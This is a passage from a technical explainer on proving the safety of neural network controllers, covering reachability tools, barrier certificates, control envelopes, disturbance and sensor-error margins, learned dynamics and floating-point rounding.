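| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| TORA (a cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
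| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |

CORA, which uses zonotopes, is faster than CLIPPER on the three problems in which a vehicle's changing heading rotates the reachable set. CLIPPER outputs its sets as upright boxes and has to split them more often to counter the wrapping effect. CORA does worse with more variables. It failed on attitude control and on a 12-variable airplane problem, for which CLIPPER computed the reachable sets over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds. CLIPPER's sets could not prove the airplane problem's property because the property is false.

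Akinwande and colleagues also tested two older tools that turn the whole problem into mixed-integer optimisation, as LipMIP does for Lipschitz constants. These tools support only four of the 12 problems, mainly because they require ReLU controllers. On the unicycle problem, one took 66 minutes and the other took four and a half hours, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds.

No tool in the comparison proved the quadrotor or docking properties. The docking problem has only four state variables, so having few variables does not guarantee an easy proof. ReachECO verified a docking task over a much longer horizon, but for controllers that are constant on each cell of a grid.

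Akinwande and colleagues ran these tests themselves, with discrete steps instead of the competition's continuous motion, so the results do not replace the competition's own. They had to modify immrax and CROWN-Reach to work with steps, and warn that performance in continuous time may not carry over to discrete time.

Shen and Chou's tests from May 2026 involve larger systems, including a 72-variable model of six quadrotors that pull on one another as if connected by springs. On one consumer graphics card, DiffReach computed sets for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each in about 0.2 seconds. The ranges of the position variables were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Simulations can miss extreme cases, so the true ratio may be lower.

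On an arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the sets were looser. The horizontal position of the arm's tip spanned a range of 0.48 in simulations, while DiffReach gave a range of 0.84. Dividing the starting set into 512 parts reduced DiffReach's range to 0.74 and increased the run time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. The tests on the quadrotors and the arm measured the size of the sets but did not check whether they overlapped an unsafe set, so they are not directly comparable with the proofs in the table.

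Long horizons remain difficult. Shen and Chou ran a single quadrotor with a neural network controller for up to five times as long as in their main tests. In 42% of runs, the computed set became infinitely large, so it could not rule out any unsafe state. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw reduced that share to 24%. Among the sets that stayed finite at the longest horizon, the median volume was about six times the volume that simulations covered.

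### Guarantees without a time limit

Many machines need a safety guarantee that lasts longer than a few seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, whose safety should not depend on the length of the trip. Extending the horizon step by step can never cover all future times, so a proof for unlimited time needs a property that stays true from one step to the next.

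#### Contraction

A growth factor L below 1 in a suitable norm can give a guarantee for all time, but only if L is valid everywhere the trajectories go. The confinement argument from the workspace section provides such a region if the limit of the displacement bound, β/(1 − L), is smaller than the distance from X_safe to the edge of the workspace.

Contraction in a fixed norm also forces the system to come to rest, because the steps shrink towards zero. The car from the earlier sections moves 3 millimetres at every step, so its growth factor cannot be below 1 on any region that contains its trajectories for ever, whatever the norm or the controller. If the network ignores p_x, an engineer can leave out that coordinate and look for contraction in p_y and heading alone, since both approach constant values when the car settles into driving parallel to the wall.

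#### A set that returns inside an earlier one

Step-by-step sets can also prove safety for all time. Suppose the set at step 12 lies entirely inside the set at step 8. Any state in the set at step 12 then moves into the set at step 9, and the sequence repeats. The sets from step 8 to step 11 therefore form an invariant set together. If none of the sets up to step 11 overlaps X_unsafe, the controller is safe forever.

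In the one-dimensional example, linear bounds with α = 0.5 map the interval [−1, 1] into [−0.75, 0.75]. The second interval lies inside the first, so a single step proves safety for all time. The displacement bound cannot give this kind of proof, because its balls never shrink.

The argument requires each set to contain every successor of every state in the set before it. Concrete sets have this property, but symbolic sets may not, because they cover only trajectories from the initial states. Suppose the only trajectory is 0, 1, 0.5, 10. The interval from 0 to 1 is a valid over-approximation at step 1, and the single state 0.5 is valid at step 2. The second set lies inside the first, but the trajectory leaves both at the next step, when it reaches 10.

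The over-approximation must also be tight enough to shrink along with the true set. In the one-dimensional example, every trajectory converges to zero, but intervals computed without the link between state and command grow by 50% per step, so they never return inside an earlier set. Teuber and colleagues report that errors of this kind prevented leading step-by-step tools from giving guarantees for unlimited time in their tests.

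#### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function B that gives every state a number, and it proves safety without computing a reachable set. For a system that moves continuously, it must meet three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B equals zero, it decreases along the system's motion.

To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to raise B from zero or below to a positive value. It can't, because B is falling wherever it equals zero.

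When a system moves in steps, B can go from negative to positive without equaling zero, so the third condition has to change. One version requires that if B is zero or negative at a state, it is also zero or negative at the next state. For x(i+1) = 0.5x(i), with starts between −1 and 1 and unsafe states at |x| ≥ 3, the function B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most zero at every start and at least 8 at every unsafe state. If B is zero or negative, x² is at most 1, so the next value of B is at most 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.

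Finding B is usually the hard part, and engineers often train a neural network to serve as B. The usual method trains B on sampled states, runs a verifier, adds any counterexamples to the samples and repeats. Li and colleagues' verifier works only on boxes, but the third condition applies only to states where B is zero or negative. They therefore rewrite conditions of this kind so that the verifier can check them throughout a box. For the third condition, it checks that at every state either B is positive or the requirement on the next state holds. Checking the requirement alone throughout the box would reject many valid certificates.

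*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. At each training step, the method uses zonotopes to bound B over all unsafe states and all starting states. It then repeatedly splits the state space and discards pieces where B cannot be zero. On the remaining pieces, it bounds how fast B changes along the motion. The training error measures how far these bounds are from meeting the three conditions, so an error of zero proves that B meets them.

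Tests of the new method covered 13 systems with two to nine state variables, each repeated with ten random initial networks. The method succeeded in every run, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates training and verification, succeeded in 70% to 90% of runs on three of the systems and in all runs on the other ten. On one system with eight variables, FOSSIL took 48 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for the new method. On another with two variables, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

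The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network and level of splitting for each system. In further tests on the system that had taken 19 seconds, a network with one linear layer never produced a certificate within 10,000 rounds of training. On a system with three variables, two deeper networks failed in every run when the splitting was too coarse. A failed run does not show that the system is unsafe, because another network or finer splitting might succeed.

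The 13 systems have no separate neural network controller. An engineer could substitute a controller into the equations of motion, but the method would then have to bound a more complicated function. The proof also covers only a bounded region of the state space, so it again needs the workspace assumption. A trajectory that left the region could re-enter at an unsafe state. Treating the edge of the region as unsafe prevents this, because B must then be positive there and no trajectory can reach it.

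#### Proving a set of permitted actions first

Teuber and colleagues divide the proof into two parts, both of which use a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions at each state without choosing among them. In the first part, an engineer proves in a formal logic that the system stays safe for all time if the controller takes only permitted actions. The second part checks that the neural network always chooses a permitted action.

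In the braking example from the repair section, the gap to the obstacle shrinks by the current speed v at every step, and braking lowers the speed by 1. If the speed is a whole number and the vehicle brakes continuously, it travels v(v + 1)/2 before stopping. It can therefore still avoid a crash if

gap ≥ v(v + 1)/2.

The envelope always allows braking, but it allows the vehicle to keep its speed only if the condition will still hold after the next step, which requires a gap of at least v(v + 3)/2. If the condition holds at the start, it always holds under these rules, so the states that satisfy it form an invariant set.

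The remaining check involves only the network. The envelope must permit the network's command at every state in the invariant set. The controller that brakes only when the gap is 3 or less fails this check at a gap of 6 and a speed of 3, because keeping that speed requires a gap of at least 9. The check finds the mistake three steps before the crash without simulating those steps, and no error accumulates over time.

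The condition contains v(v + 3)/2, which is quadratic, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace nonlinear conditions with linear approximations and run a standard verifier. When the verifier reports an input that may violate the property, they use exact arithmetic to check the region around that input, where a ReLU network is affine. For ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, this method either proves the property or finds a real violation.

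They applied the method to adaptive cruise control, steering under uncertainty and an aircraft collision avoidance system. For the aircraft system, they proved safety for all time in some scenarios and listed the regions of failure in others. Violating an envelope doesn't always mean that the network will cause a crash, because the envelope can forbid safe actions.

Unlike a finite-horizon bound, this method requires an envelope that has been proved safe. Experts have published suitable envelopes for some systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance. For a new machine, an engineer may have to find the invariant set and prove the envelope safe before examining the network.

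### When the simple bound is enough

The displacement bound is still useful alongside these methods, for example to screen controllers. Once the engineer has β and L, testing a horizon takes one line of arithmetic. If the controller passes, it needs no further analysis up to that horizon. Otherwise, the engineer can analyze it with a tool such as CLIPPER. Screening may save little time if a graphics processor is available. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, DiffReach took about 2 milliseconds, and splitting the starting set into eight parts added another 3 milliseconds and reduced the volume of the result by 70%.

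The bound has a clearer advantage while an engineer is still choosing the weights. The limits on β and L are explicit inequalities, and any weights that satisfy them keep the guarantee. Shen and Chou train networks to have small reachable sets by adding the size of the sets to the training error. This made the sets much tighter with only a slight loss of performance. But the software has to recompute the sets throughout training, and a small training error does not prove that the final controller is safe. The sets can also become large enough early in training to make learning unstable, so Shen and Chou start with short horizons and gradually lengthen them.

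The bound works best with a short horizon and a large margin. If L is 1.05, the ten-step bound is 12.6β, only 26% more than the 10β it would be if the steps did not grow. With the same L, a robot whose state is its position and whose first step is at most 2 centimetres cannot travel more than about 25 centimetres in ten steps. If every obstacle is further away than that at the start, the robot cannot hit one during those steps. The neural network needs no guarantee beyond them if a trusted backup controller can take over within the ten steps and keep the robot safe from any position it might have reached.

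## Motion between control updates, disturbances and model error

The displacement bound assumes that x(i+1) = F(x(i)) gives the next state exactly, and it covers only the moments when the controller updates its command. But real machines keep moving between updates, wind pushes them off course, their sensors are slightly wrong, and no model matches them perfectly. Guarantees for neural network controllers often leave these effects out. For example, *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) trains a robot's controller to avoid collisions and bounds how badly it can still violate safety, but assumes exact knowledge of the robot's discrete-time dynamics.

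If an engineer can put an upper limit on one of these effects, a larger margin can pay for it.

### Movement between updates

Suppose a weight on a spring swings back and forth exactly once between updates. Its state is the same at every update, so in a discrete-time model the weight never moves and β is zero. The test then certifies every horizon, even if there is an obstacle in the middle of the swing.

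To rule this out, we need to bound how far the state can move while the controller holds its command constant. Let M be the speed of the state at the update, and let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of its velocity as a function of the state, with the command fixed. Once the state has moved a distance r, its velocity differs from the velocity at the update by at most Λr, so its speed is at most M + Λr. The distance r therefore grows at a rate of at most M + Λr. Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the rate into a limit on the distance after a time τ:

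r(τ) ≤ (M/Λ)(e^(Λτ) − 1).

The formula above is the continuous counterpart of the displacement bound. If we divide the time τ into n short steps, the state moves a distance of about Mτ/n in the first step, and the growth factor per step is 1 + Λτ/n. The sum of these distances approaches the formula as n increases.

For a robot with M = 2 metres per second, Λ = 1 per second and τ = 0.1 seconds, the bound is 2(e^0.1 − 1), or about 0.21 metres. At a constant 2 metres per second, the robot would move 0.2 metres in that time.

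To cover all times up to the horizon, the engineer adds a second condition, D(T−1) + r(τ) < d, to the condition D(T) < d. Suppose the margin d is 1 metre, D(T−1) is 0.8, D(T) is 0.95 and r(τ) is 0.21. The robot is safe at every update, but 0.8 + 0.21 is more than 1, so the proof no longer rules out a collision between the last two updates. M has to cover every state a trajectory could occupy at an update, and Λ has to hold wherever the state goes between updates. The engineer can find a suitable region with the enclosure methods from the section on the workspace.

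### How other methods pay for held commands

Researchers have studied this problem mostly for *control barrier functions*, which are barrier certificates that a controller uses while running. At each update, the controller chooses a command that keeps the barrier function from rising too fast as the state approaches the unsafe set. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the usual condition relies on the controller computing and applying its input continuously. If the controller checks the condition only at updates, the state can violate it between them.

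*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares several margins that fix this. Each margin keeps the system out of a strip just inside the boundary of the safe set, so a narrower strip leaves more of the set usable. The table shows the narrowest strip each method can achieve for a unicycle that must avoid an obstacle of radius 10. The widths are in units of the barrier function, which here is roughly the distance to the obstacle.

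| What the method bounds between updates | Update every 0.1 s | Every 0.01 s | Every 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved, with an exponential formula | 1.2 × 10^42 | 420 | 0.010 |
| Distance moved, as top speed times interval | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Change in the safety condition itself | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative of the barrier function | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

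The first row comes from earlier work and has the same form as the Grönwall bound, but it uses the highest speed in the safe set instead of the speed at the update. The exponential is then unnecessary, because the state can't move faster than that. Multiplying that speed by the interval gives a valid bound that is smaller than the first row's by a factor of more than 10^42 at the longest interval.

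The weight on the spring shows the same difference. If we scale velocity so that the state traces a circle of radius A, the Grönwall bound on the state's distance from its starting point over one full swing is about 534A. The speed is constant, so multiplying it by the time gives a bound of 6.3A. The true maximum distance is 2A. The Grönwall bound is useful when the engineer knows the speed only at the update, and when Λτ is small.

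The second-derivative method in the last row improves faster than the others as the interval shrinks. It uses the barrier function's rate of change at the update, so the only error comes from changes in that rate, and this error is proportional to the square of the interval. In a simulated corridor 0.3 units wide, this method let the unicycle through, while the best of the other methods made it stop.

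The same idea applies to the robot that moves at 2 metres per second. If it kept its velocity from the update, it would move 0.2 metres in a known direction. By the Grönwall argument, its true position is within 0.21 − 0.2, or about 0.01 metres, of that predicted position. An engineer who tracks the direction therefore needs an allowance of 1 centimetre instead of 21.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves safety at all times using a condition that the controller checks only at updates, provided the condition includes a margin proportional to the time between updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations. It proves that trajectories stay in a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding the command between updates is small enough, which frequent updates can ensure. If the enlarged set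 contains no dangerous states, the result also proves that the system avoids them.

The ReachECO repair method needs no separate margin, because Kresse and colleagues enclose every state the system could pass through while the controller holds its command, and check the whole enclosure against the unsafe set.

### Disturbances

Now suppose that something pushes the state by at most ε at every step, so that

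x(i+1) = F(x(i)) + w(i), with ‖w(i)‖ ≤ ε.

The earlier derivation compared each step with the one before it. If we did that here, we would have to count the disturbance twice, because the push can reverse direction from one step to the next and change the length of the step by 2ε. We get a better bound by comparing each state with the start. The displacement at step i+1 splits into three parts:

x(i+1) − x(0) = [F(x(i)) − F(x(0))] + [F(x(0)) − x(0)] + w(i).

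If L is a Lipschitz constant of F, the first part is at most L times the displacement at step i. The second is the undisturbed first step, which is at most β, and the third is at most ε. The displacement therefore starts at zero, and at each step the bound is multiplied by L and increased by β + ε. After T steps it is

(β + ε)(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)).

This derivation needs a true Lipschitz constant, not just a growth factor that holds along each trajectory, because x(i) and x(0) are generally not consecutive states. The proof that trajectories stay in the workspace is the same as before, except that β + ε replaces β.

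In the one-dimensional example with u = −5x, β is 0.5, L is 0.5 and the margin is 2. With ε = 0.2, the bound approaches 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 as T grows, so the test passes for every T. With ε = 0.5, the bound approaches 2.0, which equals the margin. The test still passes for every finite T, but the gap between the bound and the margin shrinks towards zero. For any larger ε, the test fails once T is large enough, and with ε = 0.6 it certifies only three steps.

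A constant outward push of ε moves the resting point from zero to 2ε, so trajectories from this initial safe set never reach an unsafe state if ε is below 1.5. The test proves safety only up to a third of that value because it also counts movement away from the nearest unsafe state.

If the engineer bounds the system and controller separately, L is 1.5 and, without disturbances, the test certifies two steps. It still certifies two with ε = 0.2, but only one with ε = 0.3.

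The same formula covers known errors in the model. The published car model moves the car in a straight line during each step and applies the turn afterwards, but a real car turns as it drives. With a turn command of 8.35 radians per second, the largest the published β allows for, the two motions end at most 0.13 millimetres apart after one step. With L = 1.067, an error of this size at every step would add only about 1.1 millimetres to the seven-step bound.

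Some disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, have no upper limit. For these, the engineer can choose an ε that the noise rarely exceeds. If the chance of exceeding it is 0.1% at each step, the chance of exceeding it at least once in ten steps is at most 1%, so the ten-step guarantee holds with at least 99% probability.

### Sensor errors

A sensor error during the run makes the controller respond to the wrong state. If the true state is x and the reading is x + e, the command changes by at most L_u‖e‖, where L_u is the controller's Lipschitz constant. The command affects the next state through g(x), so the error adds at most

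‖g(x)‖ L_u ‖e‖

to ε. In the one-dimensional example, g is 0.1 and L_u is 5, so a reading that is off by 0.4 has the same effect as a push of 0.2. A steep controller can cost the engineer twice, once through L and once through ε. If L_u is a local bound, it must also hold at the misread states, which can lie slightly outside the workspace.

The same formula covers delays. If the state moves at up to 2 metres per second, a reading that is 0.02 seconds old is off by at most 0.04 metres.

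The formula doesn't apply to controllers that are constant on the cells of a grid. Near the border of a cell, even a tiny sensor error can make the controller issue the neighbouring cell's command. A proof that allows for such errors would have to consider both commands there.

These errors add up to a single ε. The robot in the previous section, with a first step of at most 2 centimetres and L = 1.05, can move about 25 centimetres in ten steps. If disturbances, sensor errors and model errors add up to 5 millimetres per step, the bound rises to about 31 centimetres. Movement between updates often adds less to the bound, because the engineer adds it only once, while ε is added at every step and then multiplied by L at each later step.

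### Dynamics learned from data

Sometimes engineers have no equations for a machine and fit a model to measurements instead. They then need to know how wrong the model can be in states they have not measured. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, obtain ε from the Lipschitz constant of the error, meaning the difference between the true next state and the predicted one. At a new state and command, the error is at most the error at the nearest training point, plus this Lipschitz constant times the distance to that point. Over a whole region, this gives

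ε = (Lipschitz constant of the error) × (largest distance to a training point) + (largest training error).

In a one-dimensional example from the paper, the constant is 0.19, no point in the region is further than 0.36 from the data, and the largest training error is 0.12, which gives ε = 0.19. More data would reduce the distance, and a better fit would reduce the training error.

No one can calculate the Lipschitz constant of the error, because it depends on the unknown true dynamics, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it statistically. They draw many batches of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope in each batch. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed when the batches are large. They fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the recorded slopes, take the fitted limit as their estimate, and add an allowance for uncertainty in the fit. They then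 test statistically whether the distribution matches the data.

The estimate exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability, which Knuth and colleagues set to 97.5%. They estimate three constants this way, one for the error and two for the learned model, so the overall guarantee holds with a probability of 0.975³, or about 93%. Because the learned model is a known neural network, an engineer could in principle prove bounds on its two constants, but Knuth and colleagues found that a method with tight bounds could not handle networks as large as theirs.

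This probability applies to the estimates, not to individual runs. If the estimates are high enough, every run is safe for all time. If one is too low, the controller might fail every time it visits a certain area. The 97.5% is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. As with sampled network slopes, the samples can all miss a narrow steep region, and the statistical test cannot then detect it.

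The method also assumes the true system is deterministic. With noise, two measurements at the same state and command can give different results, which would make the slope between them infinite.

The error bound ε holds only near the training data, so Knuth and colleagues plan paths that stay at least ε inside this trusted region. At each step, the controller calculates a command that would bring the learned model exactly back to the plan, so the real system ends up within ε of the plan and errors don't accumulate. This method requires at least as many independent commands as state variables, which rules out a car that can only steer.

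One test of the method used a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six commands. It took 9 million data points for training and another million to estimate the constant for the error, which gave ε = 0.134. The quadrotor stayed within about 0.01 of its plans and did not collide in any of 500 runs with obstacles. With a planner that ignored the trusted region, it strayed from its plans by more than 10 on average. The bound was much tighter in a two-dimensional example, where ε was 0.215 and the largest observed deviation was 0.199.

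### Rounding errors and the deployed network

The proofs so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this rounding can invalidate a proof. They studied image classifiers and a verifier meant to either prove that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification or find a change that does.

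They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then had the verifier find the altered image that came closest to being misclassified. They made random changes of around 0.0000002 to this image until rounding errors made the network misclassify it. They found such images for several standard ways of running the same network, searching separately for each because each rounds differently.

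Careful verifiers allow for the rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough, because these verifiers still bound the ideal network instead of the one that runs on the machine. The machine's output also depends on the order of operations. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Parallel hardware may change the order from run to run, so the same input can produce different outputs.

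Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations used to run them and behave differently in a particular environment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly. Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, but an untrusted supplier might sell one as a controller.

Rounding error can be large even in a simple controller. The controller u = −5x can be written as −5((2^24 + x) − 2^24), which is mathematically equivalent. But in single precision this form outputs zero for every x from 0 to 1, so the command can be wrong by as much as 5. In the one-dimensional example, this would add 0.5 to ε.

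Rounding errors in an ordinary controller are usually tiny. If the engineer can prove that the deployed command is always within η of the ideal one, the next state changes by at most ‖g(x)‖η, which is included in ε like any other error. The computer must also round β and L up when calculating them. A controller that picks from a list of manoeuvres, as ACAS Xu does, needs more care because a tiny error in the scores can change which manoeuvre it picks.

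Fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention, can also avoid the problem because its rounding errors have a known limit. The logic circuits that Kresse and colleagues repair need no floating-point multiplication, so the verifier can use the exact command that the circuit produces in each cell.

### Staying close to a trusted controller

Many machines already have a conventional controller that engineers trust. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far the system with the neural network can deviate from a reference model with such a controller. Both start from the same state, so the deviation starts at zero, then grows because the network's commands differ from the trusted controller's and the real dynamics differ from the reference model. The method limits both differences and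 uses semidefinite conditions to bound their combined effect.

A bound on the deviation from the reference trajectory could prove safety directly. For example, if the reference trajectory stays at least half a metre from every obstacle and the deviation never exceeds 0.3 metres, the system with the network is safe.

However, the published bounds limit the deviation accumulated over time, not the deviation at each moment. For a robot arm, Zenati and colleagues prove that the norm of the deviation is at most 12% of the norm of the reference angle, where each norm is the square root of the signal's square integrated over time. If the reference angle is 1 radian for ten seconds, this allows the arm to be off by a full radian for 0.14 seconds. The paper includes a theorem that bounds the largest deviation at any moment, but the software they used could calculate only the accumulated bound. They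 draw the 12% as a band around the reference angle, and the simulated arm stays inside it, but the calculated bound doesn't guarantee this.

The proof's weakest input is the limit on how much the network's commands differ from the trusted ones. Zenati and colleagues read this limit from a graph, but a full proof would need a verified bound.

For a planetary lander, the limits on accumulated deviation are between 10% and 20% for position and between 1% and 2.5% for velocity. Zenati and colleagues report that two simulated descents stay within the expected region, but they label one a failed landing. Staying close to a reference doesn't help much if the reference itself is poor, and a deviation that is harmless at high altitude may matter at touchdown.

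### Testing the allowances on a machine

The tests by Zenati and colleagues, Breeden and colleagues, and Knuth and colleagues were all simulations, although Zenati and colleagues call their two tests "real-world experiments". A simulation can show that a method works when errors stay within their assumed limits, but not that a real machine's errors stay within those limits, because the researchers choose which errors to simulate.

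An engineer can test the bound ε on a physical machine by comparing the measured state at each step with the model's prediction from the previous measurement. If the difference exceeds ε plus an allowance for errors in the two measurements, at least one assumption is false and the certificate no longer applies. A long record without such a difference is good evidence for ε, but only for the conditions in which the machine has run.
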